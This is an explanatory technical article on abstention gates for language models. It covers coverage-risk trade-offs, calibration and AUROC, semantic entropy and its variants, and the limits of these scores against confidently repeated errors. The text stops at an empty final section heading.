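# When a language model should withhold a claim: semantic entropy, self-knowledge and third-party evidence

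## What an abstention gate decides and how it is scored

A large language model will answer almost any question, and its false answers read just like its true ones. An abstention gate checks a claim after the model produces it and before the reader sees it. The gate scores the claim, compares the score with a threshold, and then lets the claim through, weakens it ("possibly", "according to the company") or withholds it.

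The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read print garbled by worn type and device noise, and looked for the design that makes the fewest errors at a given rate of rejected characters. Later writers call this a reject option, or selective prediction. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, give two reasons to reject a case: the machine cannot distinguish between the candidate answers, or the case is too unlike its training data.

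Language models add two difficulties that character readers don't have. They can word the same answer in many ways, and their statements can be true without evidence to support them. A character reader picks from a short fixed list, and its reading is either right or wrong. The meaning of "abstention" has also broadened. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses the word to cover refusals of harmful requests as well. In the narrower sense, an abstention gate's decision depends on truth and evidence, not harm.

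### Where a model's answers come from

A model writes in tokens, pieces of words that often run to three or four characters. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, given the question and the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

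$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose someone asks a model what year the fictional Tarn Head lighthouse opened, and the true answer is 1874. After the words "It opened in", the model might give the token "18" a probability of 0.9, and after "18" it might give "74" a probability of 0.5 and "47" a probability of 0.3. The continuation 1874 then has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and 1847 has 0.27. Software that always takes the most probable token will write 1874 every time. Many systems instead draw each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so one run can produce 1874 and the next 1847 when only the random seed, the number that starts the draw, has changed. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks a token other than the most probable one. When it is close to zero, this almost never happens.

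The 0.45 is the probability of writing certain tokens, not the probability that the date is right. Some of the total probability also goes to other wordings of the same date. Semantic entropy addresses this problem by measuring disagreement in meaning.

Many systems also use retrieval. They first search the web or a private collection, then add the passages they find to the model's input along with the question. A gate can then check a claim against text from outside the model.

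### Three failures under one name

People say "hallucination" for at least three different failures, and the lighthouse will do for all of them.

Suppose ten runs give 1874 four times, 1847 three times, 1891 twice and 1902 once. If a wrong date reaches the reader, it is a confabulation, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, because another run might well have produced a different one. This sense of the term comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), which gives a medical example. Asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model given identical instructions sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

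Now suppose that all ten runs give 1847. Perhaps an old guidebook printed that date, and a hundred websites copied it and ended up in the training data. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this kind of repeated error from confabulation because it has a different cause. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for it by drawing fifteen random answers in addition to the model's most probable one. They classed a wrong answer as a repeated error only if all sixteen answers meant the same. A mistake that appears in only fourteen of the fifteen random answers therefore goes in the other class, so the two classes are better thought of as the ends of a scale.

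A claim is unsupported when the evidence does not back it, whether or not it is true. Suppose the system retrieves the harbour board's annual report, which describes the lamp and the keepers' wages but gives no opening date, and the model answers 1874. The date is right, but the answer would mislead anyone who took it for a summary of the report. If an unsupported claim is false, it is also a confabulation or a repeated error.

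Treating unsupported claims as false can greatly inflate a measured hallucination rate. Many question-answering tests grade a model against a reference answer of a few words, so a reply may add a true detail that the reference doesn't support. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) separates two grading standards. Under the support standard, an answer fails if it contains any claim that does not logically follow from the reference. Under the correctness standard, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false claim. A human annotator labelled 900 answers by correctness, and seven language models then graded the same answers. When prompted to grade by support, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers from the small model Mistral-7B that the annotator had passed. This put Mistral's hallucination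 rate at 99%, compared with 51% under the human labels. When GPT-5.4 was prompted to grade by correctness, the excess fell to about 8 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 3 points too high even with the support prompt, so the measured rate also depends a good deal on how the grading model applies its instructions.

The technical terms don't help here because papers define them differently. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) follows the benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) in calling a hallucination "intrinsic" if the supplied text does not support it, and "extrinsic" if what the model should have learned in training does not support it. Valjakka and colleagues use an older scheme, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one goes beyond it. The answer 1874, based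 on the harbour board's report, is therefore intrinsic under the first scheme and extrinsic under the second.

### A score, a threshold and an action

In its simplest form a gate has a score $s$, a threshold $\tau$ and two possible actions. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the standard definition for classifiers, which carries over to a question $x$ and a proposed answer $\hat{y}$:

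$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \hat{y} & \text{if } s(x,\hat{y}) \ge \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A second, lower threshold allows a third action. A system might assert claims that score above 0.9, hedge those between 0.6 and 0.9, and withhold the rest. Wen and colleagues define a refusal function that ranges from 0 (answer) to 1 (full refusal), and they treat everything in between as partial abstention.

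The threshold reflects how much error the operator will tolerate. It adds no information to the score, so no threshold can fix a score that ranks false claims above true ones. The most important choice is therefore what the score measures. It can measure agreement (whether the model's answers match when it answers the same question several times), knowledge (whether its output or internal states indicate that it would get the question right), or support (whether the available evidence backs the claim). For support, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) presents a two-stage procedure in which human annotators judge whether an identified source supports a statement.

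Gates built on agreement, knowledge and support can give different verdicts on the same claim. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct. If the model gives this answer on every run, the agreement and knowledge gates both pass it, but the support gate blocks it because the document contradicts it. If the model had copied 2001 from the document, the support gate would have passed a false claim. Neither behaviour is a malfunction, because someone who wants to know when Google began needs 1998, while someone who wants a faithful summary of the document needs 2001, preferably with a warning. Agreement and knowledge can also differ, as in the lighthouse example, where the model answers 1847 on all ten runs and passes the agreement gate although it does not know the date.

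### Coverage and risk

Two numbers describe what a gate does to a set of questions. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of the answers given that are wrong. With $C$ correct answers and $E$ wrong ones among $N$ questions, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes them,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}.$$

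A system that never answers has zero coverage, and its risk is undefined. Coverage and risk need to be considered together because either is easy to improve alone. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied the trade-off between them mathematically in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They note that rejecting every case eliminates all error. They also prove that, for some data, guaranteeing zero error requires rejecting every case, even with simple classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line.

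Published evaluations often report a single number all the same. An example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, shows what goes wrong. System A answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. System B answers 80% and gets 90% right. For 10,000 questions the counts are these:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 495 | 7,200 |
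| Wrong answers | 5 | 800 |
| Withheld | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Risk | 1% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers / all questions) | 0.05% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy (correct answers / all questions) | 4.95% | 72% |

A has a much lower hallucination rate and B has much higher accuracy, but neither result shows which system abstains better. Both metrics mostly reflect how much a system abstains, because a withheld answer counts the same as a correct one in the hallucination rate and the same as a wrong one in overall accuracy. If B withheld 7,500 of its 8,000 answers at random, about 50 wrong ones would remain and its hallucination rate would drop from 8% to 0.5%, even though it had become no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

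Comparing risk alone is not enough either, because the two systems have different coverage. B might also reach 99% if it kept only its 500 most confident answers. Even B's risk and coverage together are compatible with either an excellent gate or a useless one. If all 2,000 withheld answers would have been wrong, no gate could have done better at 80% coverage. If 1,800 of them would have been right, B's gate did no better than withholding answers at random, since the withheld answers were as accurate as the ones it gave. Wen and colleagues therefore also list measures of over-abstention, such as the share of answerable questions that a system declines.

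Evaluators can compare systems using a risk-coverage curve. They move the threshold from strict to lax and record the risk at each level of coverage; a better system has lower risk at the same coverage. Rabanser and Papernot describe the ideal curve. If a model would answer a share $a$ of all questions correctly, a gate that ranked its answers perfectly could answer up to that share with no errors. At a higher coverage $c$, accuracy could be at most $a/c$. The strict end of a measured curve is less reliable because few answers remain there. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns against interpreting risk figures based on fewer than 50 answers. A system with 5% coverage needs a test of 1,000 questions to produce 50 answers.

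### Ranking and calibration

To judge the score apart from any threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a random correct answer as more trustworthy than a random wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not measure how often the model is right, and Rabanser and Papernot note that a higher AUROC does not always go with a better curve of accuracy against coverage.

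Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers prove right: of the answers to which a calibrated system gives 80%, four in five are correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_b$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|.$$

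Calibration and ranking are different properties, and an abstention gate depends on ranking. A model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but a gate can't use those identical scores to choose which answers to withhold. If a model instead gives each correct answer 0.99 and each wrong one 0.98, it is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.985 separates the answers perfectly. Rabanser and Papernot find that the common fix for calibration, which rescales all scores but keeps their order, does little for abstention because the ranking stays the same. Rescaling still matters to a reader who sees the percentage, or to an operator who wants a threshold of 0.9 to correspond to a nine-in-ten chance of being correct.

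AUROC can also show how well a score that works on one of the gate's questions works on another. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on three small open models. On short factual questions that the models answered from memory, every family of scores did better than chance. On spotting answers that strayed from a supplied document, the same families fell towards 0.5, the level of chance. For one of the models, Llama-2-13B, the best predictor of an unsupported answer was its length, with an AUROC of 0.75, while the best actual uncertainty score reached 0.69. Longer answers have more room for an unsupported sentence, and the share containing one rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. The ranking of the scores also changed with the task. For a given model, the rank correlation between one dataset and another averaged between 0.09 and 0.13, where 0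 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. The models are old and small, and newer ones may behave differently, but a score's record on trivia questions gives little reason to expect the same record on documents.

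## Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning

An agreement gate has to turn a batch of answers to one question into a single number. The usual choice is entropy, a measure from information theory of how widely probability spreads over a set of outcomes. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i,$$

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. When one outcome has all the probability, the entropy is 0. When ten outcomes have a tenth each, it is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. For language models the hard part is deciding what counts as an outcome.

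### Why the entropy of wordings misleads

A model gives probabilities to strings of tokens, so the obvious way to compute entropy is to treat each distinct string as a separate outcome. Suppose ten runs on the Tarn Head question produce ten differently worded sentences that all give the same year, such as "It opened in 1874", "Tarn Head lighthouse opened in 1874" and "The year was 1874". Counted as strings, their entropy is 2.30 nats, the highest that ten answers can reach. A gate that used this score would withhold the date even though every run agreed on it.

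In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy, which adds together the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing before computing the entropy. They illustrate the need for this with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If it gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is still 0.94, although the two Paris answers have a combined probability of 0.9. The semantic entropy in the second case is 0.33.

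Sentence length also distorts the score. An answer's probability shrinks with every token, so long answers add more to the entropy whether or not the model is uncertain. The common correction, length normalisation, averages the log-probability per token instead of summing it, which in effect assumes that uncertainty doesn't depend on length. Farquhar and colleagues use it and say that it has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

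### From ten answers to one score

Semantic entropy is the entropy over the meanings of a model's answers. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probability in each group, and computes the entropy over the groups.

Farquhar and colleagues compute the entropy from ten answers sampled at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. They then sample one more at temperature 0.1 as the model's best answer and grade that one. The entropy is therefore a score for the question, and it would be the same whether the graded answer was 1874 or 1847.

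A sampling temperature that is too low makes the answers nearly identical and hides the model's uncertainty, but one that is too high causes mistakes the model would not otherwise make. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues found that the details of sampling made little difference.

Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The question matters because "1874" asserts nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What year did the lighthouse open?" it means the same as the full sentence. To test for entailment, the software can use a general language model, prompted to classify one answer as entailing, contradicting or neutral towards the other, or a small model trained only for that task, such as DeBERTa, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The software compares each answer in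 turn with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none match. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but this method usually needs far fewer comparisons, and only nine if all the answers agree. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, DeBERTa's judgements of whether answers meant the same thing were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

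The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

Nobody can list every meaning a model might express, so in practice the sum runs over the groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$ found in the sample, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1:

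$$\text{SE}(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat{P}(C_i)\,\ln \hat{P}(C_i), \qquad \hat{P}(C_i) = \frac{P(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j} P(C_j \mid x)}.$$

The rescaling is necessary because length-normalised probabilities can add up to more than 1. Suppose three wordings of the answer 1874 have length-normalised probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one wording of 1847 has 0.6. The groups add up to 2.4 and 0.6. Dividing both by the total of 3.0 gives 0.8 and 0.2, and an entropy of 0.50 nats. The 2023 version of the method averaged the groups' log-probabilities without weighting them. In a blog post about the later paper, Farquhar and colleagues report that the weighted form works much better, although in theory the two have the same expected value.

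Some commercial services return text without probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues propose discrete semantic entropy, which sets $\hat{P}(C_i)$ to the share of sampled answers that fall in group $i$. It did about as well as the full version, and it is easy to compute by hand. If six of ten answers give 1874, three give 1847 and one gives 1902, then

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

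The table compares this with other batches of ten, using counts for both kinds of entropy.

| Ten sampled answers | Group sizes | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six say 1874, three 1847, one 1902, all in different words | 6, 3, 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Ten phrasings of 1874 | 10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Ten phrasings of 1847, which is wrong | 10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Five say "1998", five say "1 October 1998" | 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

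Ten phrasings of the wrong date score 0, just like ten phrasings of the right one, so a repeated error passes the gate.

### When the grouping goes wrong

An even split between "1998" and "1 October 1998" has a semantic entropy of 0.69, the same as an even split between "1998" and "1989", even though the first two answers don't conflict. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so a test that requires entailment in both directions counts them as different meanings. In a real case from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1 October 1998" on some runs and "1998" on others. The reference answer was 1998, so semantic entropy flagged a correct answer as a confabulation, while ordinary entropy over wordings did not.

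The software can also group answers that differ in meaning. Encephalitis is inflammation of the brain, but when the question was what it inflames, the software put "brain" and "central nervous system" in one group. Farquhar and colleagues mention this case in their blog post and advise anyone deploying the method to look at real groupings from their own application first. Splitting one answer into two groups makes a gate withhold too much, but merging a right answer with a wrong one is worse for the reader because it hides the disagreement the gate is meant to detect.

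Even with perfect grouping, semantic entropy can be high when a question has many right answers. Ten runs of "Name a river in Europe" might give ten different rivers, all correct, and score the maximum of 2.30. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, built a test set of 131 questions, one of which has 722 acceptable kinds of answer. They describe scores of this type as indicators of diversity in meaning, which need not come from error.

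### What the first experiments found

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, where the model reads a passage and answers questions about it. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.9 distinct answers out of ten when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the distinct answers gave an AUROC of 0.79 there, nearly as good as semantic entropy, but only 0.66 on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues write in their blog post that software bugs made these 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

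Farquhar and colleagues then ran a larger experiment on six open models, using Llama 2 Chat in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct in two (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct in one (7 billion). They took 400 test questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), the life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic (SVAMP). The models answered in one sentence. They were given no supporting passages, because with passages they made too few mistakes to study. GPT-3.5 judged entailment, and GPT-4 graded the answers against the reference answers.

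Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Length-normalised entropy over wordings scored 0.691, and P(True), the probability a model gives to its proposed answer being correct, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token, scored 0.687 and did worse on kinds of question absent from its training. Semantic entropy needs no such training, and its score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

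The grading counted every wrong answer, including repeated errors, which semantic entropy is not designed to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat the figures as a lower bound on how well it finds confabulations. They also infer that arbitrary errors made up a large share of the total, because the trained classifier, which could in principle learn to spot any kind of error, did worse than a method that finds only arbitrary ones. That inference applies to the models tested, which all date from 2023, and need not hold for models that make fewer such errors.

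Semantic entropy's lead over P(True) is less secure than its lead over entropy computed on wordings. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested both semantic entropy and P(True) on the same five collections in *Kernel Language Entropy*. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, P(True) beat semantic entropy on four of them, including by 0.86 to 0.74 on the life sciences and 0.74 to 0.62 on arithmetic, and trailed by 0.01 on trivia. With the 40-billion-parameter Falcon, each method did better on two collections and they tied on the fifth. These rankings may depend on the experiment's use of DeBERTa to judge entailment and a small Llama model to grade the answers. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

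### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph makes many claims, so two versions may agree on some and differ on others. Regenerating each sentence doesn't help much, because one run may describe the subject's family and another their career. This variation in topic doesn't show that the model is uncertain about the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues get around this by turning each claim back into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and extracted 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 gave three short answers to each question, with the preceding text as context. The claim's score was the entropy over these three answers plus the original claim, averaged over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question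 contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided", they set the entropy for that question to its maximum.

This experiment used the discrete version of semantic entropy because GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either P(True) or a plain question about whether the claim was likely to be true. It also left a more accurate set of claims than P(True) when the gate rejected less than 20% of them, but P(True) did slightly better at higher rejection rates. Since 20% of the 150 claims is only 30, that slight advantage may reflect a difference of only a few claims.

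Most of the procedure's own errors came from the questions, which sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim. The procedure also needs a lot of computation. Each claim takes two calls to write questions and eighteen to answer them, so a biography of average length (442 characters) needs about 140 extra generations, not counting the entailment checks.

### Replacing hard groups with degrees of similarity

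For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues loosened the grouping rule so that two answers counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would have put "1998" and "1 October 1998" together, but it can make the entropy depend on the order in which the software takes the answers. "1998" also matches "3 May 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998". If the software takes "1998" first, all three answers go into one group and the entropy is 0. If it takes "1 October 1998" first, "3 May 1998" starts a second group and the entropy rises.

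In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) object generally to grouping answers one at a time because of this dependence on order. The dependence can arise under the strict rule too, since entailment models make mistakes. Their method lets an answer belong partly to several groups and uses an adjustable form of entropy to set how much weight rare meanings get.

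The kernel language entropy of Nikitin and colleagues does without groups altogether. It links every pair of answers with a strength $W_{ij}$ that depends on how close their meanings are. Each direction of the comparison contributes 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Two copies of "1998" therefore have a link of strength 2, "1998" and "1 October 1998" have 1.5, and "1998" and "1989" have 0. With $D$ the diagonal matrix of each answer's total link strength, the method computes

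$$L = D - W, \qquad K = e^{-tL}, \qquad \text{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$ after rescaling so that they add up to 1. They play the part that group probabilities play in semantic entropy. The setting $t$ controls how far similarity spreads along the links. At $t = 0.3$, five answers of "1998" and five of "1 October 1998" score 0.31, while five of "1998" and five of "1989" score 1.37. Semantic entropy gives 0.69 to both. (Ten identical answers score 0.15 at this setting, a little above zero.) Nikitin and colleagues also prove that for any grouping there is a choice of $K$ that reproduces semantic entropy exactly, so the older method is a special case of theirs.

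Across 12 models and five collections, kernel language entropy outperformed each earlier method in most comparisons. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.14 higher than that of semantic entropy, depending on the collection. With the 40-billion-parameter Falcon, the difference ranged from 0.02 lower to 0.11 higher. The method still samples ten answers, and the extra matrix arithmetic takes almost no compute compared with running the model. But it needs entailment judgements for all 45 pairs of answers, because it doesn't sort them into groups, which would let it skip some comparisons.

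*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) also groups answers by meaning, but without an entailment model. It turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups the answers by distance. Each group then has a typical member that a person can inspect. On four models with about 7 billion parameters, the method was competitive with the entailment version but did worse in places, so its advantage is simplicity more than better detection.

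It has three weaknesses. Li and Du point out that embeddings can place contradictory statements about the same thing close together, such as "opened in 1874" and "opened in 1847", so they combine embeddings with entailment. The grouping also depends on two thresholds, which Raveendran and colleagues tune for each model and collection to get the best AUROC. This tuning requires answers already marked right or wrong, which the original method did not need. Finally, as they describe the procedure, it forms a single group only when the embeddings are practically identical, so ten real paraphrases of one date would still be split into at least two groups.

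### Correcting for meanings that never came up

Ten answers are a small sample. A meaning with a 5% chance on each run has about a 60% chance of never appearing in ten runs, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Discrete semantic entropy gives no probability to meanings missing from the sample, so on average it underestimates the true entropy.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a few catches, and McCabe and colleagues borrow their solution. The Good–Turing estimate takes the share of probability already covered by the sample to be $1 - f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of groups with a single member and $n$ the number of answers. The reasoning is that many one-off answers suggest many more to come. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, the covered share is 0.9. A standard correction multiplies each group's share $\hat{p}_i$ by this number, $\hat{C}$,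 and gives extra weight to groups that the sample could easily have missed:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \ln(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}.$$

In the example, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06. The estimate fails when all ten answers differ, because the covered share is then zero, and it leaves the entropy unchanged when every group contains at least two answers. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, computed from graded entailment scores between the answers.

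The true entropy is unknown, so they substituted semantic entropy computed from 100 samples and their token probabilities. Across five models and four question collections, their corrected score from ten samples came closer to that value than the uncorrected score in all 20 combinations. The difference was largest on the life-science questions, which often have several acceptable answers. For Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the correction reduced the mean squared error on these questions from 1.79 to 0.69.

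A gate, however, needs a score that ranks questions well, and a score that is too low for every question can still do that. McCabe and colleagues compared ten methods by their AUROC at detecting wrong answers. Their corrected entropy did better than the other versions of semantic entropy, including the full version with token probabilities. But kernel language entropy and two estimates of how many different meanings the model could produce, neither of which uses entropy, scored highest. The count of distinct answers, which Kuhn and colleagues had tried as a rough check, is one of the better scores available when corrected for unseen meanings.

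*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026), a follow-up, refines the estimate of the missing probability. It looks for a share $m$ such that, if the sample has missed $m$ of the probability, the share that a sample of this size would be expected to miss, calculated from $m$, is also $m$. In simulations with ten draws from 72 known distributions, this gave lower errors than most rival estimators, especially when there were more possible outcomes than draws. A variant came third overall at detecting wrong answers from language models. Both corrections are arithmetic on answers the system already has, so they add no calls to the model that answers.

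### Comparing several versions of the model

Drawing more samples from one model shows more of what that model tends to write, but not whether the same training data could equally well have produced a model that prefers another answer. To address this, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, create several versions of a model by leaving the original unchanged and fine-tuning several small sets of added weights, called adapters, on the same data with different settings.

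Each adapter assigns a probability to each candidate answer. The lowest of these is the answer's lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. Suppose the adapters assign probabilities of 0.50 to 0.70 to 1874 and 0.15 to 0.35 to 1847. The system answers 1874, because 0.50 is higher than 0.35. If one adapter instead assigns 0.40 to 1874 and 0.55 to 1847, the ranges overlap and the system returns both dates. For free-form answers, the system first groups the wordings by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and then compares the groups.

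On multiple-choice questions, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the system committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time and was right in 89% to 98% of those cases. When Manchingal and colleagues corrupted the supporting text, it committed 65% to 71% of the time, down from 87% to 92%. On free-form questions with supporting text, they report that the system was more accurate than the baselines, which include semantic entropy, when each answered the same share of questions. The gain was up to 19 percentage points on CoQA and up to 9.5 on TriviaQA. These are the largest gains, and they come from questions whose answers the model could read in a passage, unlike the questions in the 2024 experiment.

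The rule has no threshold to set, which Manchingal and colleagues present as an advantage. But they also prove that adding an adapter can widen the ranges but never narrow them, so a system with ten adapters will commit less often than one with only the first five. The number of adapters therefore partly controls how often the system commits, as a threshold would. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and every adapter must be trained separately and run at each step of writing an answer.

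### What the score costs, and cheaper substitutes

Generating ten extra answers to a question takes about eleven times as much computation as answering it once. Farquhar and colleagues estimate the total at roughly ten times and suggest that about five samples are plenty.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid nearly all of this extra computation at answer time. They sample ten answers to each training question, compute the semantic entropy, and label each question high or low. They then train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label from the model's hidden states during a single answer. Training requires no correct answers, since the labels come from disagreement among the model's own answers. The probe works almost as well on the hidden state just before the first word of the answer, so a gate could decline a question before the model writes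 anything.

To check that the probe had detected uncertainty rather than a quirk of the questions, Kossen and colleagues gave a small Llama 2 model the supporting passages for TriviaQA. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although the probe had never trained on questions with passages. On the life-science collection, however, they suspect that the probe used a shortcut, because many of those questions have yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for disagreement, and a probe can score well just by recognising such questions.

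When the test questions resembled the training questions, these probes did about as well as probes trained on right and wrong answers. On unfamiliar sets of questions, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.10 higher, but they still did worse than semantic entropy computed from actual samples. The probes require access to a model's hidden states, so they can't be used on models available only through a company's service.

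*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of uncertainty estimation methods and the computation they need, using twelve open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on questions about images. The cost column gives computation as a multiple of that needed to answer once, and the other columns give AUROC by length of answer. Token entropy here means the highest next-token entropy at any point in an answer generated at temperature 1.

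| Method | Cost | Short | One sentence | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Token entropy | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 6× | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

P(True) needs little computation here because the model judges its answer without seeing any others. In the 2024 experiment, the model also saw the ten sampled answers, so P(True) took about as much computation as semantic entropy. On this evidence, semantic entropy is hard to justify, since P(True) matches its overall score with less than a fifth of the computation. Semantic entropy is particularly weak on short answers. On multiple-choice questions, the ten answers fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, and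 when they all fall into one group, the score is 0, so it can't distinguish between such questions. The sampling methods did better on long answers, but only in small and medium models. In the largest models, with 26 to 72 billion parameters, P(True) scored 0.76 on long answers, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy.

Seifi and colleagues also tried choosing the method by answer length, using token entropy for short answers and P(True) for longer ones. This matched the overall AUROC of kernel language entropy but used only twice the compute of a plain answer, compared with eleven times for kernel language entropy. They then measured the share of questions a gate could let through if at most one in five of the answers it let through could be wrong. The share was 46% with kernel language entropy and 48% with the combined method. The models answered 61% of the questions correctly on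 average, so a gate that ranked their answers perfectly could have let through about 76%.

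## Wrong answers that a model repeats with confidence

A repeated error, such as 1847 for the Tarn Head lighthouse, can pass an agreement gate because sampling does not test whether a stable answer is true. Five identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of 0. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this limit in *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's announcement of the 2024 paper: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." In the paper, Farquhar and colleagues trace such mistakes to false training data, flawed reasoning and training objectives that reward bad behaviour, and argue that these causes need separate remedies.

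### From stability to truth

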